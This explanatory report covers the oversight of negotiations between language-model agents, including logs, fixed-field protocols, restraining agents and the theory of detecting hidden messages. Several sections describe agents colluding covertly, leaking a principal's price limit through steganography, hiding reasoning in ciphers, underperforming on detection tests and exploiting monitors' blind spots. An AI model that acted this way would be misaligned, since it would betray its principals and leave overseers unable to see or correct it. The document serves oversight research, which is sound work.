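# Overseeing negotiations between AI agents that are too fast or too opaque for people to follow

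## How AI agents negotiate and where people lose track

In automated negotiation, computer programs exchange offers on behalf of people or organisations until they reach an agreement or give up. Computer scientists have worked on it since at least 1980, and the auctions that place advertisements on web pages have long used a simple form of it. More recently, companies have begun to hand bargaining to AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents can haggle in ordinary sentences over almost anything, faster and in far greater numbers than the people who deploy them can follow. What can people still guarantee about these exchanges through stored records, rules that keep messages readable, audits afterwards, or a second agent that restrains the first?

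### One sale, two limits

An agent here is a program that pursues a goal over several steps and can act as well as write. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a repeating loop in which the language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. The agent on the other side, usually run by someone else, is the counterparty.

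Suppose a courier firm wants to buy a used delivery van and will pay at most $11,000, while the seller will take no less than $9,000. Economists call these limits reservation prices, and any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal. The seller's agent asks for $12,500, the buyer's agent offers $8,000, and after a few more messages they agree on $10,600. That is $1,600 above the seller's limit and $400 below the buyer's. If the seller's limit had been $11,500, no price would have suited both sides, and the agents should have ended the negotiation without a deal.

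Each side normally keeps its limit secret, because a counterparty that learned it could hold out for it. The final price doesn't show the overseer, the person or program responsible for watching the negotiation, whether the limit stayed secret. If a manager at the courier firm sees a price of $10,600, inside the $11,000 limit, the agent may have bargained well against a stubborn seller or may have revealed the limit in its second message. To tell which happened, the manager needs the log, the stored record of messages, actions and times.

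Many negotiations also involve more than a price. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two travellers' assistants that want the same holiday lodging for the same date. One traveller cares about the beach and the other about public transport, so one assistant might give way in return for a payment. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the traveller wants, which is harder to write as a rule than a price cap.

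A negotiation is not binding until the commitment, which can be a signature, a payment or an executed order. The counterparty then ships goods or sets stock aside, and the first organisation can no longer undo the deal on its own. As Reid and colleagues point out, it has to rely on cooperation, contract terms or the law, all of which work at human speed.

### Fixed protocols and free bargaining

Early systems limited the kinds of messages that agents could exchange. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) specified how computers in a network could share out work by negotiating. A machine with a task announces it, machines that might be able to do it send bids, the first machine awards the contract to a bidder, and the winner reports back when it has finished. Smith demonstrated the scheme on a problem in distributed sensing. Because there are only a few kinds of message, each with one meaning,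 a simple program can check whether every machine is following the rules.

The scheme works best when the machines share a goal. A selfish contractor could bid for every task and then carry out only the profitable ones. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser addressed this in 1995 by adding a preset penalty for backing out. Rules can handle rivalry as long as the designers anticipate how the machines might exploit them.

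Agents built on language models can bargain without such constraints. One might write, "We could do $10,300 if you collect by Friday, but another buyer is coming at four." That sentence contains an offer, a condition and a claim that may be false. Game theorists call claims like the last one cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Bargaining freely lets agents find trades nobody designed for, such as a lower price for early collection. But a checking program then has to interpret language, and may misread it.

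A compromise is to let agents talk freely but force the important terms into fixed fields for price, quantity and delivery date. Reid and colleagues rate this among the most useful technical controls. They also note that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can still mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver.

### Too fast to stop, too obscure to understand

People can lose track of a negotiation because the deal closes before anyone can step in, or because the exchange is so opaque that a person could read all of it and still not understand it. These problems need different remedies. Slowing the agents down won't make a coded message readable, and people still can't step in on a deal that closes in 50 milliseconds, even if every message has to be in plain English.

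Tomašev and colleagues expect the speed problem to grow. They coin the term "high-frequency negotiation", after the high-frequency trading in which algorithms buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, and they find it plausible that users will favour ever faster bargaining to get better deals. They argue that because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to supervise them in real time and will need safeguards in place beforehand. They base this forecast on the analogy with trading and offer no measurements of agent bargaining to support it.

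Suppose a negotiation runs to 20 messages of 60 words each, or 1,200 words in total. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At about 240 words a minute, one negotiation takes 5 minutes to read, so someone reading for eight hours could get through 96 a day. A platform with a million negotiations a day would need roughly 10,400 full-time readers. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the number could range from about 8,300 to 14,300, without allowing for breaks or time to think.

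That estimate of 1,200 words may be too low. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) examined the logs of a team of five agents working on short factual questions. One question, about the US cities in which presidents were born, took the agents 90 messages and 7,230 words, or about 30 minutes of reading. Another, about a baseball player's 1977 season, took 71 messages and 6,368 words, or about 27 minutes. Both answers were wrong, so a reader would also have had to find the mistake. These agents were cooperating, and a negotiation over a van may well be shorter. Still, the five experienced developers whom Epperson and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft found it hard to make sense of long agent conversations.

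A rule that held every deal for 24 hours would give people time to step in, but the same 10,400 readers would still be needed every day. Reviewers under that kind of load stop reading carefully. Reid and colleagues describe how they come to over-trust the system, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them, often long before anything visibly goes wrong.

More readers would not cure opacity. In its mildest form, every message is in plain English but the plan is scattered across several agents' messages and working notes, so no single log holds all of it. Legibility, the degree to which a person can understand a message or record correctly, can fall a good deal further than that:

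- In steganography, an agent hides a message inside one that looks ordinary.
- In emergent communication, agents develop a code through training or repeated interaction, and nobody designed it.
- In latent communication, agents skip text and pass each other internal numerical states.

Rivals can also keep prices high without exchanging any messages, just by reacting to each other's prices. A complete record of their communications would not reveal this tacit collusion.

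An overseer can look instead at an agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, separate from the messages it sends to others. Reid and colleagues consider these traces one of the best monitoring tools available, but an unreliable one, because a trace does not always match the strategy the model then follows, and training for performance can make it harder to read. They cite Anthropic's model Fable 5, which tended to produce illegible traces after such training.

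### Four points at which oversight can act

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to divide the oversight of agents into three practices: steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it. They treat approval requests as part of monitoring. For negotiations, it makes sense to count the check at commitment separately, because commitment creates an obligation.

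Limits set before the bargaining starts take up no time during it. The courier firm can cap the price at $11,000, list the sellers its agent may deal with and block access to every account but one. When agents negotiate at machine speed, such limits may be most of the control people have. But a limit only prevents problems that somebody foresaw. The price cap doesn't prevent a poor deal at $10,900, or stop the agent from promising the seller repeat business that nobody authorised.

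Live monitoring could catch that promise while there is still time to withdraw it, but it is also where speed causes the most trouble. Passi and Singh argue that it involves all the information overload of an audit and adds a time limit, since the person watching has to interpret events while the agent is still acting. A pause button helps little if that person can't tell when to press it. Better agents may even make the job harder, because people grow complacent when they watch a system that almost always works.

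A check at the moment of commitment lets the agents negotiate as fast as they like, because only the last step has to wait. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. A few days into the negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Checking again at the moment of purchase would have prevented this. Other versions include human approval above a certain value, a step in which both agents restate the terms in a fixed format, and a clearance period during which either principal can cancel. Trading halts on stock exchanges are a similar but blunter measure. These checks cause delay, and checking the final terms still won't show how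 the agents arrived at them.

An after-the-fact audit, an examination of logs and outcomes once the negotiation is over, has no such deadline, and the auditor can check how the agents reached the deal as well as its terms. Passi and Singh show why both matter. Scientists in the laboratory asked an agent to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. Its figures fell within the accepted range, so anyone who checked only the output would have approved them. The log showed that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. An agent can reach a fair-looking price for a van by the same kind of luck. The weakness of an audit is that the money has already been spent, so what the auditor learns mostly protects later deals.

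Oversight at all four points takes more attention than people can supply. A restraining agent, an AI agent that monitors another agent, mediates with it, persuades it to back down or stops it, could in principle fill the gap. Before deployment, it could play the counterparty in rehearsals and look for limits that fail. During the bargaining, it could read every message as it is sent. At commitment, it could compare the terms with the principal's instructions, approve routine deals and send unusual ones to a person. Afterwards, it could go through a million logs and pick out a few hundred for human auditors. In principle, the 10,400 readers would no longer be needed.

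A restraining agent has the same kinds of faults as the agent it restrains. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A restraining agent built on a similar model to the negotiator's may therefore miss the negotiator's mistakes. It may also be too agreeable towards the negotiator. And if developers use the restraining agent's verdicts to train the negotiator, the negotiator can learn to exploit the restraining agent's blind spots.

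So somebody has to oversee the restraining agent too. Reid and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers by slipping known bad cases into their queue and counting how many they catch, and the same test would work on a restraining agent. It measures only the kinds of failure the testers already know about, but it needs far fewer people than reading everything the agent reads.

### Who can see what

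How much an overseer can do at each point depends heavily on whose agents are negotiating. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds the agents to each other.

Under "singular governance" one organisation runs every agent. For example, a company's purchasing agent and its warehouse agent might settle how much stock to order. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) explains in its summary *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the organisation can specify, inspect, monitor and intervene on all of the agents. An overseer can have both sides' logs, reasoning traces and limits, so in principle they can work out whether a deal was a good one. The remaining difficulty is that there is a lot of material and it is scattered. Some companies will wrongly believe they are in this setting. If a customer sends an agent to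 talk to a service desk built for humans, an outside agent has joined the system and the company may not know.

Under "federated governance", several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, for instance in an online marketplace or under a standing supply contract. The courier firm still has its own agent's log and the messages the two agents exchanged, but by default it can't inspect the seller's agent, its instructions or its traces. An audit therefore covers only one side's internal records, unless the shared rules require both sides to keep compatible ones. However, a marketplace operator with data from all the participants can spot patterns that no single participant could, such as a dozen sellers whose prices rise together.

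In "open environments", nobody governs the whole system. The overseer sees only their own side and the text that arrives, and may not know who the counterparty's principal is, or even whether the counterparty is an AI. Counterparties that look separate may also share a principal, so five competing offers for a van might all come from one seller. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, and either restricting the agent to narrow tasks or having it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs registries and reputation systems that are still immature.

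Limits set before a negotiation and checks made when the agent commits to a deal are the most reliable controls across the three settings, because an organisation can impose both on its own agent without anyone else's consent. Monitoring and audit depend much more on what the other side is willing or obliged to show.

### Where agents bargain today

The commercial uses that Reid and colleagues list are further along than the theory might suggest, but they mostly have an AI agent on only one side. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate for Walmart, within parameters set in advance, with suppliers represented by people. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport, with carriers that are also largely represented by people. Having a person on the other side happens to limit these negotiations to the speed at which a person can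 answer and to language that a person understands.

Systems from vendors such as Revionics already change retail prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Advertising exchanges clear their auctions in milliseconds, and Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max set advertisers' bids automatically. Tesla's Autobidder automatically places bids for the Hornsdale battery in the South Australian electricity market. The advertising systems do not yet use agents built on language models, and none of these markets involves open-ended bargaining in natural language.

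At present, the fast systems mostly don't use language, and the agents that do mostly negotiate with people. That division looks temporary. Experiments such as Project Deal have put language-model agents on both sides of a sale, and Reid and colleagues regard agents on the suppliers' side as a near-term extension of what Pactum already does. They add that a company has no reliable way to make a counterparty disclose that it is an agent, so the change may go unnoticed. Agents are also gaining the ability to commit their users to a deal. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, where holders of some bank cards can now authorise an AI agent to complete a purchase for them.

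## Theory: when hidden meaning in messages can be detected

A complete log is of limited use if its messages mean more than they appear to. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) illustrates this problem with two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden who reads everything. If the warden spots a code, he will put them both in solitary confinement, so their messages must look innocent to him and still carry a plan.

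An overseer with a full log of a negotiation is like the warden, and agents that share a secret interest are like the prisoners. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of a procurement platform where agents for competing suppliers secretly agree who will win each round and at what price. Each bid looks defensible on its own. An agent can also work against its own principal if someone tampers with the software it runs on or plants instructions in the text it reads, as Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. The courier firm's agent could then pass its $11,000 limit to the seller's agent without writing the number. Language models already show early signs of being able to hide messages, according to Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation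 of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

Simmons found that security features can make room for hidden messages. If each message carries r bits of authentication, extra data that proves who sent it, the sender can use l of those bits for a hidden message. Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that this leaves the visible message unchanged and only weakens the authentication, from r bits to r − l. Under fairly ordinary conditions, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

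### The limit on any detector

Christian Cachin later turned the warden's problem into a statistical one. Imagine a list of every message an agent might send, with the probability of each when the agent has nothing to hide (P₀) and when it is hiding something (P₁). Cachin measures security by the divergence, or relative entropy, between the two distributions:

D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) · ln(P₀(x) / P₁(x))

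The sum runs over all possible messages x. If the distributions are identical, D is zero and the warden can do no better than guess. A scheme is "ε-secure" if D is at most ε.

For example, suppose an honest agent opens half of its messages with a greeting, while an agent with something to hide does so 50.7% of the time and is otherwise identical. The divergence between the two agents is about 0.0001 per message.

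A detector can raise a false alarm about an honest agent or miss a dishonest one. Add the two probabilities together, and a perfect detector scores 0, while one that ignores the messages and guesses scores 1. For the best possible detector,

false alarms + misses = 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any event. The alarm going off is one such event. So no detector can raise the alarm on guilty messages more often than on innocent ones by a margin greater than TV.

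TV is awkward to calculate for a long series of messages. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, who studied hidden radio signals, get around this with two standard results. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that TV is never more than √(D/2). And divergence adds up, so n independent messages with a divergence of ε each have a total divergence of nε. Together these give

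false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − √(nε/2)

The table compares the formula's results for ε = 0.0001 with the errors of the best detector in the greeting example. It assumes 20 messages per negotiation, as in the earlier estimate of reading time.

| Messages | Negotiations | Lowest sum of errors the bound allows | Best detector in the greeting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
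| 1,000 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |

At 20,000 messages the bound vanishes, so it no longer rules out a perfect detector. But in the greeting example, the best detector with that many messages would still wrongly accuse about 16% of honest agents and miss about 16% of dishonest ones. Reducing both error rates to 1% would take roughly 108,000 messages. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing a dishonest agent falls exponentially as the record grows.

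Hidden meaning is hard to detect in a single short deal. Ghanem restates the same limit for an overseer with a fixed tolerance for false alarms. The share of guilty cases caught is at most the false-alarm rate plus √(D/2), where D now covers everything the overseer sees. Suppose a platform has a million negotiations a day, 1,000 of them guilty, and a detector that falsely accuses 1% of the innocent. At 20 messages each and ε = 0.0001, the detector can catch at most 4.2% of the guilty negotiations, or 42. It would also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, enough to keep around 100 people reading full time.

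Pooling records helps only if the overseer knows which ones belong to the same agents. A thousand negotiations between the same two agents give the 20,000 messages at which the bound disappears. If the overseer pools everyone's messages and only one in a hundred comes from a dishonest agent, the greeting rate moves from 50% to 50.007%. Divergence grows with the square of this shift, so a shift 100 times smaller reduces it by a factor of 10,000, and the bound does not disappear until 200 million messages. Ghanem notes that agents can spread a hidden message over several sessions, so that a detector that starts afresh each time never accumulates enough evidence. He suggests linking sessions through stable agent identifiers, which the open environments described earlier often lack.

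Hidden meaning is harder to detect when the log is incomplete. Ghanem shows that if the overseer sees only a fraction ρ of the colluding agents' messages, chosen independently of their content, the limit on a detector's margin over guessing falls to √(ρD/2). Seeing a quarter of the messages therefore halves the limit.

All these figures assume that messages are independent, but in a negotiation each offer responds to the one before. The bound still holds if D is the divergence between whole transcripts, but simply multiplying by n no longer works. Dependence between messages can help the overseer. Pandey and colleagues describe two messages that each take one of two forms with equal probability. An honest agent chooses each form separately, while another agent always uses the same form for both. An overseer can't tell the agents apart by checking messages one at a time, but can detect the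 repetition by comparing them.

### How much fits in a long record

The same mathematics limits how much the agents can hide. A pair that hides information at a constant rate will eventually be detected, so it has to hide less in each message as the record grows. To keep the total divergence constant over n messages, the agents have to shrink the change in each one in proportion to 1/√n. The total amount they can hide is then proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n, so a record four times as long can hold only twice as much hidden content at the same risk of detection.

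Bash and colleagues prove a version of this square-root law for noisy channels, in which a sender can hide on the order of √n bits in n transmissions. If the sender tries to hide more, then as n grows, either the warden will almost certainly detect the hidden message or the receiver won't be able to decode it reliably. Where the receiver gets exactly what the sender sent, as with a text message or a computer file, the limit is slightly higher, on the order of √n log n bits.

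The law is somewhat reassuring for a company that fears an agent will smuggle out its customer database, but less so in a negotiation, where a tiny amount of information can be worth a lot. It takes one bit to tell the seller's agent whether the courier firm's limit is above $10,000, and three bits to name which of eight suppliers should win the next round. Ghanem expects most collusion between agents to need only one to three bits a round.

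Perfect hiding, where D is exactly zero, is also an exception. Longer records then don't help the warden, and the amount of hidden content can grow in proportion to the number of messages. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* treats this as unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because neither the sender nor the warden knows exactly how ordinary examples are distributed. Language models weaken that argument. Anwar and colleagues consider near-perfect imitation increasingly practical with modern generative models, since natural language offers many acceptable ways to say the same thing.

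### No sample of innocent text

Everything so far assumes that the overseer knows P₀, the distribution of innocent messages, but nobody knows it for a language model. To collect a sample of innocent text, the overseer must first decide which texts are innocent, and it can't yet tell, as Anwar and colleagues argue about reasoning traces.

Using a sample from another model doesn't solve this, because normal output varies a great deal between models and training methods. In the greeting example, if a routine update moved an honest agent's greeting rate from 50% to 52%, the change would be nearly three times the size of the signal the overseer was looking for. When sellers change models without telling anyone, a detector built on last month's messages could wrongly flag many honest sellers.

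In practice, overseers often ask another language model whether a text looks suspicious or hard to follow. Anwar and colleagues object that this check can miss hidden content in normal prose and flag strange prose that is a harmless by-product of training.

Pandey and colleagues show that even a perfect reference for honest messages would not let an auditor determine how much an agent is revealing. Their hypothetical auditor knows the exact distributions of honest messages and of the messages actually sent, and the statistics of the agent's secrets, but has no trusted record of which secret lay behind which message. Suppose the seller is equally likely to be desperate or not, and the seller's agent phrases its replies in one of two ways, using one of them two-thirds of the time. The auditor would see the same frequencies whether the agent chose its phrases at random or according to the seller's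 desperation. A single reply could therefore reveal anywhere from zero to 0.459 bits about the secret, and the auditor could not tell how much. Over two rounds with a fresh secret in each, an agent that has to answer the rounds in order could reveal up to 1.099 bits, more than twice the single-round maximum.

Checking that the agent still does its task equally well also can't rule out a leak, because an agent can keep every outcome the same and still leak a full bit. The auditor can be certain how much leaks in total only if the task's requirements fully determine either the secret or the message. An auditor can judge leaks much better by seeing each secret next to the message it produced. The courier firm can arrange that for its own agent, but a marketplace operator normally can't.

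### Testing what a message does

An overseer can do without a reference sample by studying how a message affects its reader. If two agents share a code, the receiver should be able to use the message in a way that an equally capable outsider can't. Anwar and colleagues build a measure on this idea. They show the same message to the receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both answer a question with the message and without it. Writing I_rec for the improvement in the receiver's score and I_sen for the improvement in the sentinel's, they define the steganographic gap as

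Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing the gap by I_rec normalises it to 1 − I_sen / I_rec. When positive, this value is the share of the message's usable information that the receiver can access but the sentinel can't.

Suppose an overseer suspects that the courier firm's agent is leaking its limit, and tests whether the seller's agent and the sentinel can tell if the limit is above $10,000. Without the message, each guesses correctly half the time. After reading it, the seller's agent is right 80% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The message raises accuracy by 30 percentage points for the seller's agent and 10 for the sentinel, so the gap is 20 points, or two-thirds of what the seller's agent gained.

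Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had created. In every test a single model acted as both sender and receiver by reading back its own reasoning trace, although the formula also applies to two separate agents. In one test, a Qwen model wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and a coin-tracking puzzle. The researchers scrambled a varying share of the words before showing the text to the sentinel. When the sentinel was the same Qwen model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all of them scrambled.

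Another test with the coin puzzle used versions of a model trained with four, two or no private code words. The gap was 0.92 when the four-word model was the receiver and the model without code words was the sentinel, and about zero when the receiver and sentinel were identical. Two other pairings each involved two words that the sentinel didn't know, yet one gave a gap of 0.29 and the other 0.70. Even an overseer who somehow learned the size of a codebook would therefore need to run a test to find out how much the code conceals.

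The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted a secret trigger in a program. The gap grew with the number of training examples. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family partly share a way of reading. This complicates the choice of a restraining agent, because a model closely related to the negotiator may be better at reading its codes, but the error comparison cited earlier suggests it is also more likely to make the same mistakes.

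The measure does not capture signals that anyone can read. In a simulated loan office, a model learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants, and then based its decisions on the summaries. An untrained model could predict the decisions from the tone as well as the trained model could, both with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. That is correct under the definition, because anyone could see the bias. But if the courier firm's agent writes "our limit is $11,000", the gap will also be zero even though the firm has lost its bargaining position, so an overseer needs a separate check for open leaks.

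The test depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. A sentinel less capable than the receiver may gain less from a message with no hidden meaning, creating a gap that looks like evidence of a code. A weak sentinel can also push the gap the other way. In the scrambling test, a smaller Qwen model gained more from lightly scrambled text than the receiver did, because it had more to learn, and the gap was negative. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with capable ones. When they made the sentinel reason for longer, it worked out more of the code words and the gap shrank. If the sentinel can already read the code without the overseers knowing, the gap is zero and the test can't detect the hidden meaning.

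The auditor also has to ask the right question. In one test, the same scrambled texts produced a large gap when the question was whether the text mentioned being under evaluation, but almost none when it was the answer to a mathematics problem, because the numbers were still legible. Asking several questions about known threats, such as the principal's limit, the next winner or the lowest acceptable bid, would cover more, but not a threat that nobody has thought of. A receiver might also deliberately do badly in the test. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, since ignoring the message would look odd and the receiver doesn't know how well the sentinel will score.

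Where the test works, it is good at detecting the signals that statistical detection is most likely to miss. One hidden bit in a single message may be far too faint to find by counting words, but it can produce a large gap if it tells the seller's agent whether to hold out for another $1,000.

In negotiations, the practical obstacle is access to the receiving agent. The overseer must be able to replay the message to that agent and watch its response without triggering a real purchase, and the message's effect must appear during the test. A company that runs both agents can do this after the negotiation, unless the effect would only appear after the test ends. The operator of a shared marketplace would need a rule requiring members to make their agents available for testing. In an open environment, the receiver belongs to an outside party, and the overseer may have no way to test it.

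### Detecting collusion from the outside

Without access to the receiver, an overseer is left with what researchers call black-box detection, which relies on messages, actions and times and never on a model's internals. Ghanem compares three recent approaches to collusion:

- Audit the Whisper is a black-box method that looks for statistical dependence in agents' messages. Its tests allow agents to vary their codes only within a fixed family, and the agents have no tools.
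- Colosseum, also black-box, infers collusion from the agents' behaviour. It should do well when collusion visibly distorts results and less well when the results look almost normal.
- The method behind NARCBench reads the models' internal activations and reports the strongest results of the three. One company can't use it on another company's agents.

Ghanem proposes combining several kinds of black-box evidence but has not yet tested the combination. One component compares agents with each other, so it needs no innocent text. He assumes that if suppliers are not colluding, swapping their identities in the records should not change the statistics of who wins. That assumption seems too strong for most real markets. A supplier with lower costs will win more often than its rivals, and the test could wrongly flag those wins as collusion.

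Ghanem's analysis implies that, for any tolerated rate of false alarms, there is a threshold rate of hidden communication below which no black-box detector does better than guessing. An agent with many tools has more places to hide information, so it can send the same amount with a smaller change in each place, which raises the threshold. An alert from a black-box detector can be useful evidence, but the absence of one doesn't rule out hidden communication. Agents can also collude through open and truthful statements, or without any messages, so there may be no hidden content to find. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists detecting collusion from partial observations among the work the foundation still wants to fund.

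### Closing the channel

An alternative to detecting hidden messages is to prevent them. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) showed in *Collusion-Free Protocols* that this is possible for a broad class of games. The result appears contradictory, because every secure protocol needs a lot of unpredictability to protect its secrets, yet even a small amount of unpredictable choice lets a sender hide messages that are provably impossible to detect.

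In their protocol, the players generate all their random numbers and keys before play begins, when nobody has seen any cards and there is nothing useful to leak. Once play starts, each player can choose a move, but the other players will accept only one exact message for that move. They can't predict the message, but they can verify it. If a player sends anything else, the honest players abandon the game.

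Lepinski and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds only if the game has a fixed number of stages, every move is public, and the players have some physically private way to exchange information at the start, such as sealed envelopes. Ordinary poker meets these conditions, but a version in which players announce how many cards they are replacing, but not which ones, does not. Free bargaining also fails to meet them, because two agents can haggle indefinitely and their moves are often not public.

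Even when the conditions hold, the players can communicate through the game itself. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, shelat and Visconti, describes a US spectrum auction in which bidders evaded rules against collusion by signalling through their bids. Players can also agree on a strategy beforehand, signal through the timing of their messages or share information afterwards. Two agents built on the same language model may share habits from the start, which could work much like a prior agreement.

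Sealed envelopes have no exact digital equivalent, so Alwen and colleagues route all messages through a mediator. The mediator adds randomness to messages rather than removing it. It replaces each message with a freshly randomised one that does the same job in the protocol, which destroys anything the sender hid in its random choices. They compare the mediator to Simmons's warden, except that the mediator rewrites messages as well as reading them. The players have to trust it only to prevent collusion. If it is corrupt, the protocol still keeps inputs private and results correct, but dishonest players can communicate freely through the mediator.

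A player can also send a signal by choosing when to quit, which can convey about log₂ r bits in a protocol with r rounds, or a little over 4 bits in 20 rounds. Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, cut this to a single bit, which reveals that somebody quit but not who or when. They also extended the approach from two specific tasks to any joint computation. Players in their protocol never see each other's messages, only sealed commitments to them, and each learns its result from the mediator at the end. They compare this to an auction in which an Israeli health fund put the bidders in separate rooms, searched them for phones and sent an auctioneer from door to door, a job that a server could have done.

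These mediators handle cryptographic messages, in which software can change the random part without affecting the function. The nearest equivalent for English is paraphrasing, which is much less reliable because some hidden codes survive it and a paraphraser can delete something that mattered. Anwar and colleagues had some success training a paraphraser to reduce the steganographic gap. On the coin puzzle, it almost eliminated the gap and preserved what the receiver needed, mostly by making the code readable to the sentinel. But rewording can't remove information carried by the choice of what to say. If an agent chooses to mention the delivery date and not the warranty, a faithful paraphrase will also mention the date and omit the warranty.

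Fixed fields remove much more. Pandey and colleagues tested them on a synthetic task in which one agent reads an incident report and tells another which of 16 destinations to send it to. Replacing each free-text message with a standard form that stated only the destination changed none of the receiving agent's decisions. A correct destination reveals nothing beyond the task, so the sender can leak extra information only by sending some reports to the wrong place. For a secret that is equally likely to be true or false whatever the correct destination, Pandey and colleagues prove that the leak in bits is at most twice the rate of routing errors, even if the agents share a secret key. With errors in 1.4% of cases, that limit was 0.028 bits.

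That guarantee doesn't transfer neatly to bargaining, because no opening price is correct in the way that an incident's destination can be. Even with the wording removed, the price can carry a message. Between $8,000 and $12,500 there are 4,501 whole-dollar prices, enough for about 12 bits. Allowing only multiples of $100 reduces this to 5.5 bits, and multiples of $500 to 3.3. But coarser steps block more deals. If the seller will accept no less than $10,100 and the courier firm will pay no more than $10,400, both would gain from a sale, but no multiple of $500 falls between those limits.

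The loss is greater for terms that don't fit on a scale. A form with fields for price and collection date can hold an offer of $10,300 for collection by Friday. It has no place for a set of winter tyres, or for an offer to take the van with its dented door if the seller pays for the inspection. The designer can add fields for these, but each one restores some room for hidden messages as well as some flexibility. A free-text box would restore all the flexibility, but it would also reopen the channel for hidden messages that the form was meant to close.

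## What logs, signed offers and sampled audits can prove

Most disputes over a deal don't involve hidden codes. Suppose the seller of the van later says the agents agreed on $10,900, while the courier firm says $10,600. Each firm has a log on its own server and could have edited it. Cryptographers have known for decades how to keep a record that settles such disputes between firms that don't trust each other. The same record is much less useful for finding out whether the courier firm's agent bargained well, or whether the seller's "other buyer" existed.

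### Building a record that nobody can quietly change

Such a record starts with signed messages. Each agent's software holds a private key, a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. When the seller's agent offers the van for $10,600, its software combines the private key with the exact text of the offer to produce a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the text, and nobody without the private key can make one that fits a different price. If the seller edits its copy to read $10,900, the courier firm can show the signed original.

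Signatures on separate messages don't stop a firm from deleting one or shuffling their order. For that, the firms need a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, which changes completely if a single character of the text changes. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, use one in a system for agents that bargain over insurance and business purchases. Each record holds the time, the type of decision, the inputs, the agent's reasoning trace and the outcome. Its fingerprint is

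hᵢ = H(cᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, cᵢ is the content of record i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous record. The software joins cᵢ and hᵢ₋₁ before hashing them. If someone alters record 3, its fingerprint no longer matches the one built into record 4, and the mismatch continues to the end of the log.

However, whoever keeps the chain can alter record 3 and then recompute every later fingerprint, usually in a fraction of a second. Only someone who already holds one of the old fingerprints will notice. Roy and Singh therefore publish a fingerprint of the log on a public blockchain from time to time. With one publication a day, the owner can still rewrite anything added since the last one. A published fingerprint also proves only that the records existed by the time it was published, so an agent could write a record at noon, date it nine in the morning and publish the fingerprint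 at midnight.

Two firms with opposing interests can get much of the same protection if each keeps a copy of the messages. If every message includes the fingerprint of the previous one, whichever side sent it, the seller's signature on its last offer covers the whole conversation up to that point. Neither firm can then drop an earlier message without contradicting a signature that the other holds. This doesn't work if both firms want to remove the same message, because they can sign a new history together. It also doesn't prove that the last message arrived. If the courier firm's agent sends an acceptance and gets no reply, the seller can deny receiving it, so the firms have to agree beforehand which signed message makes the deal binding.

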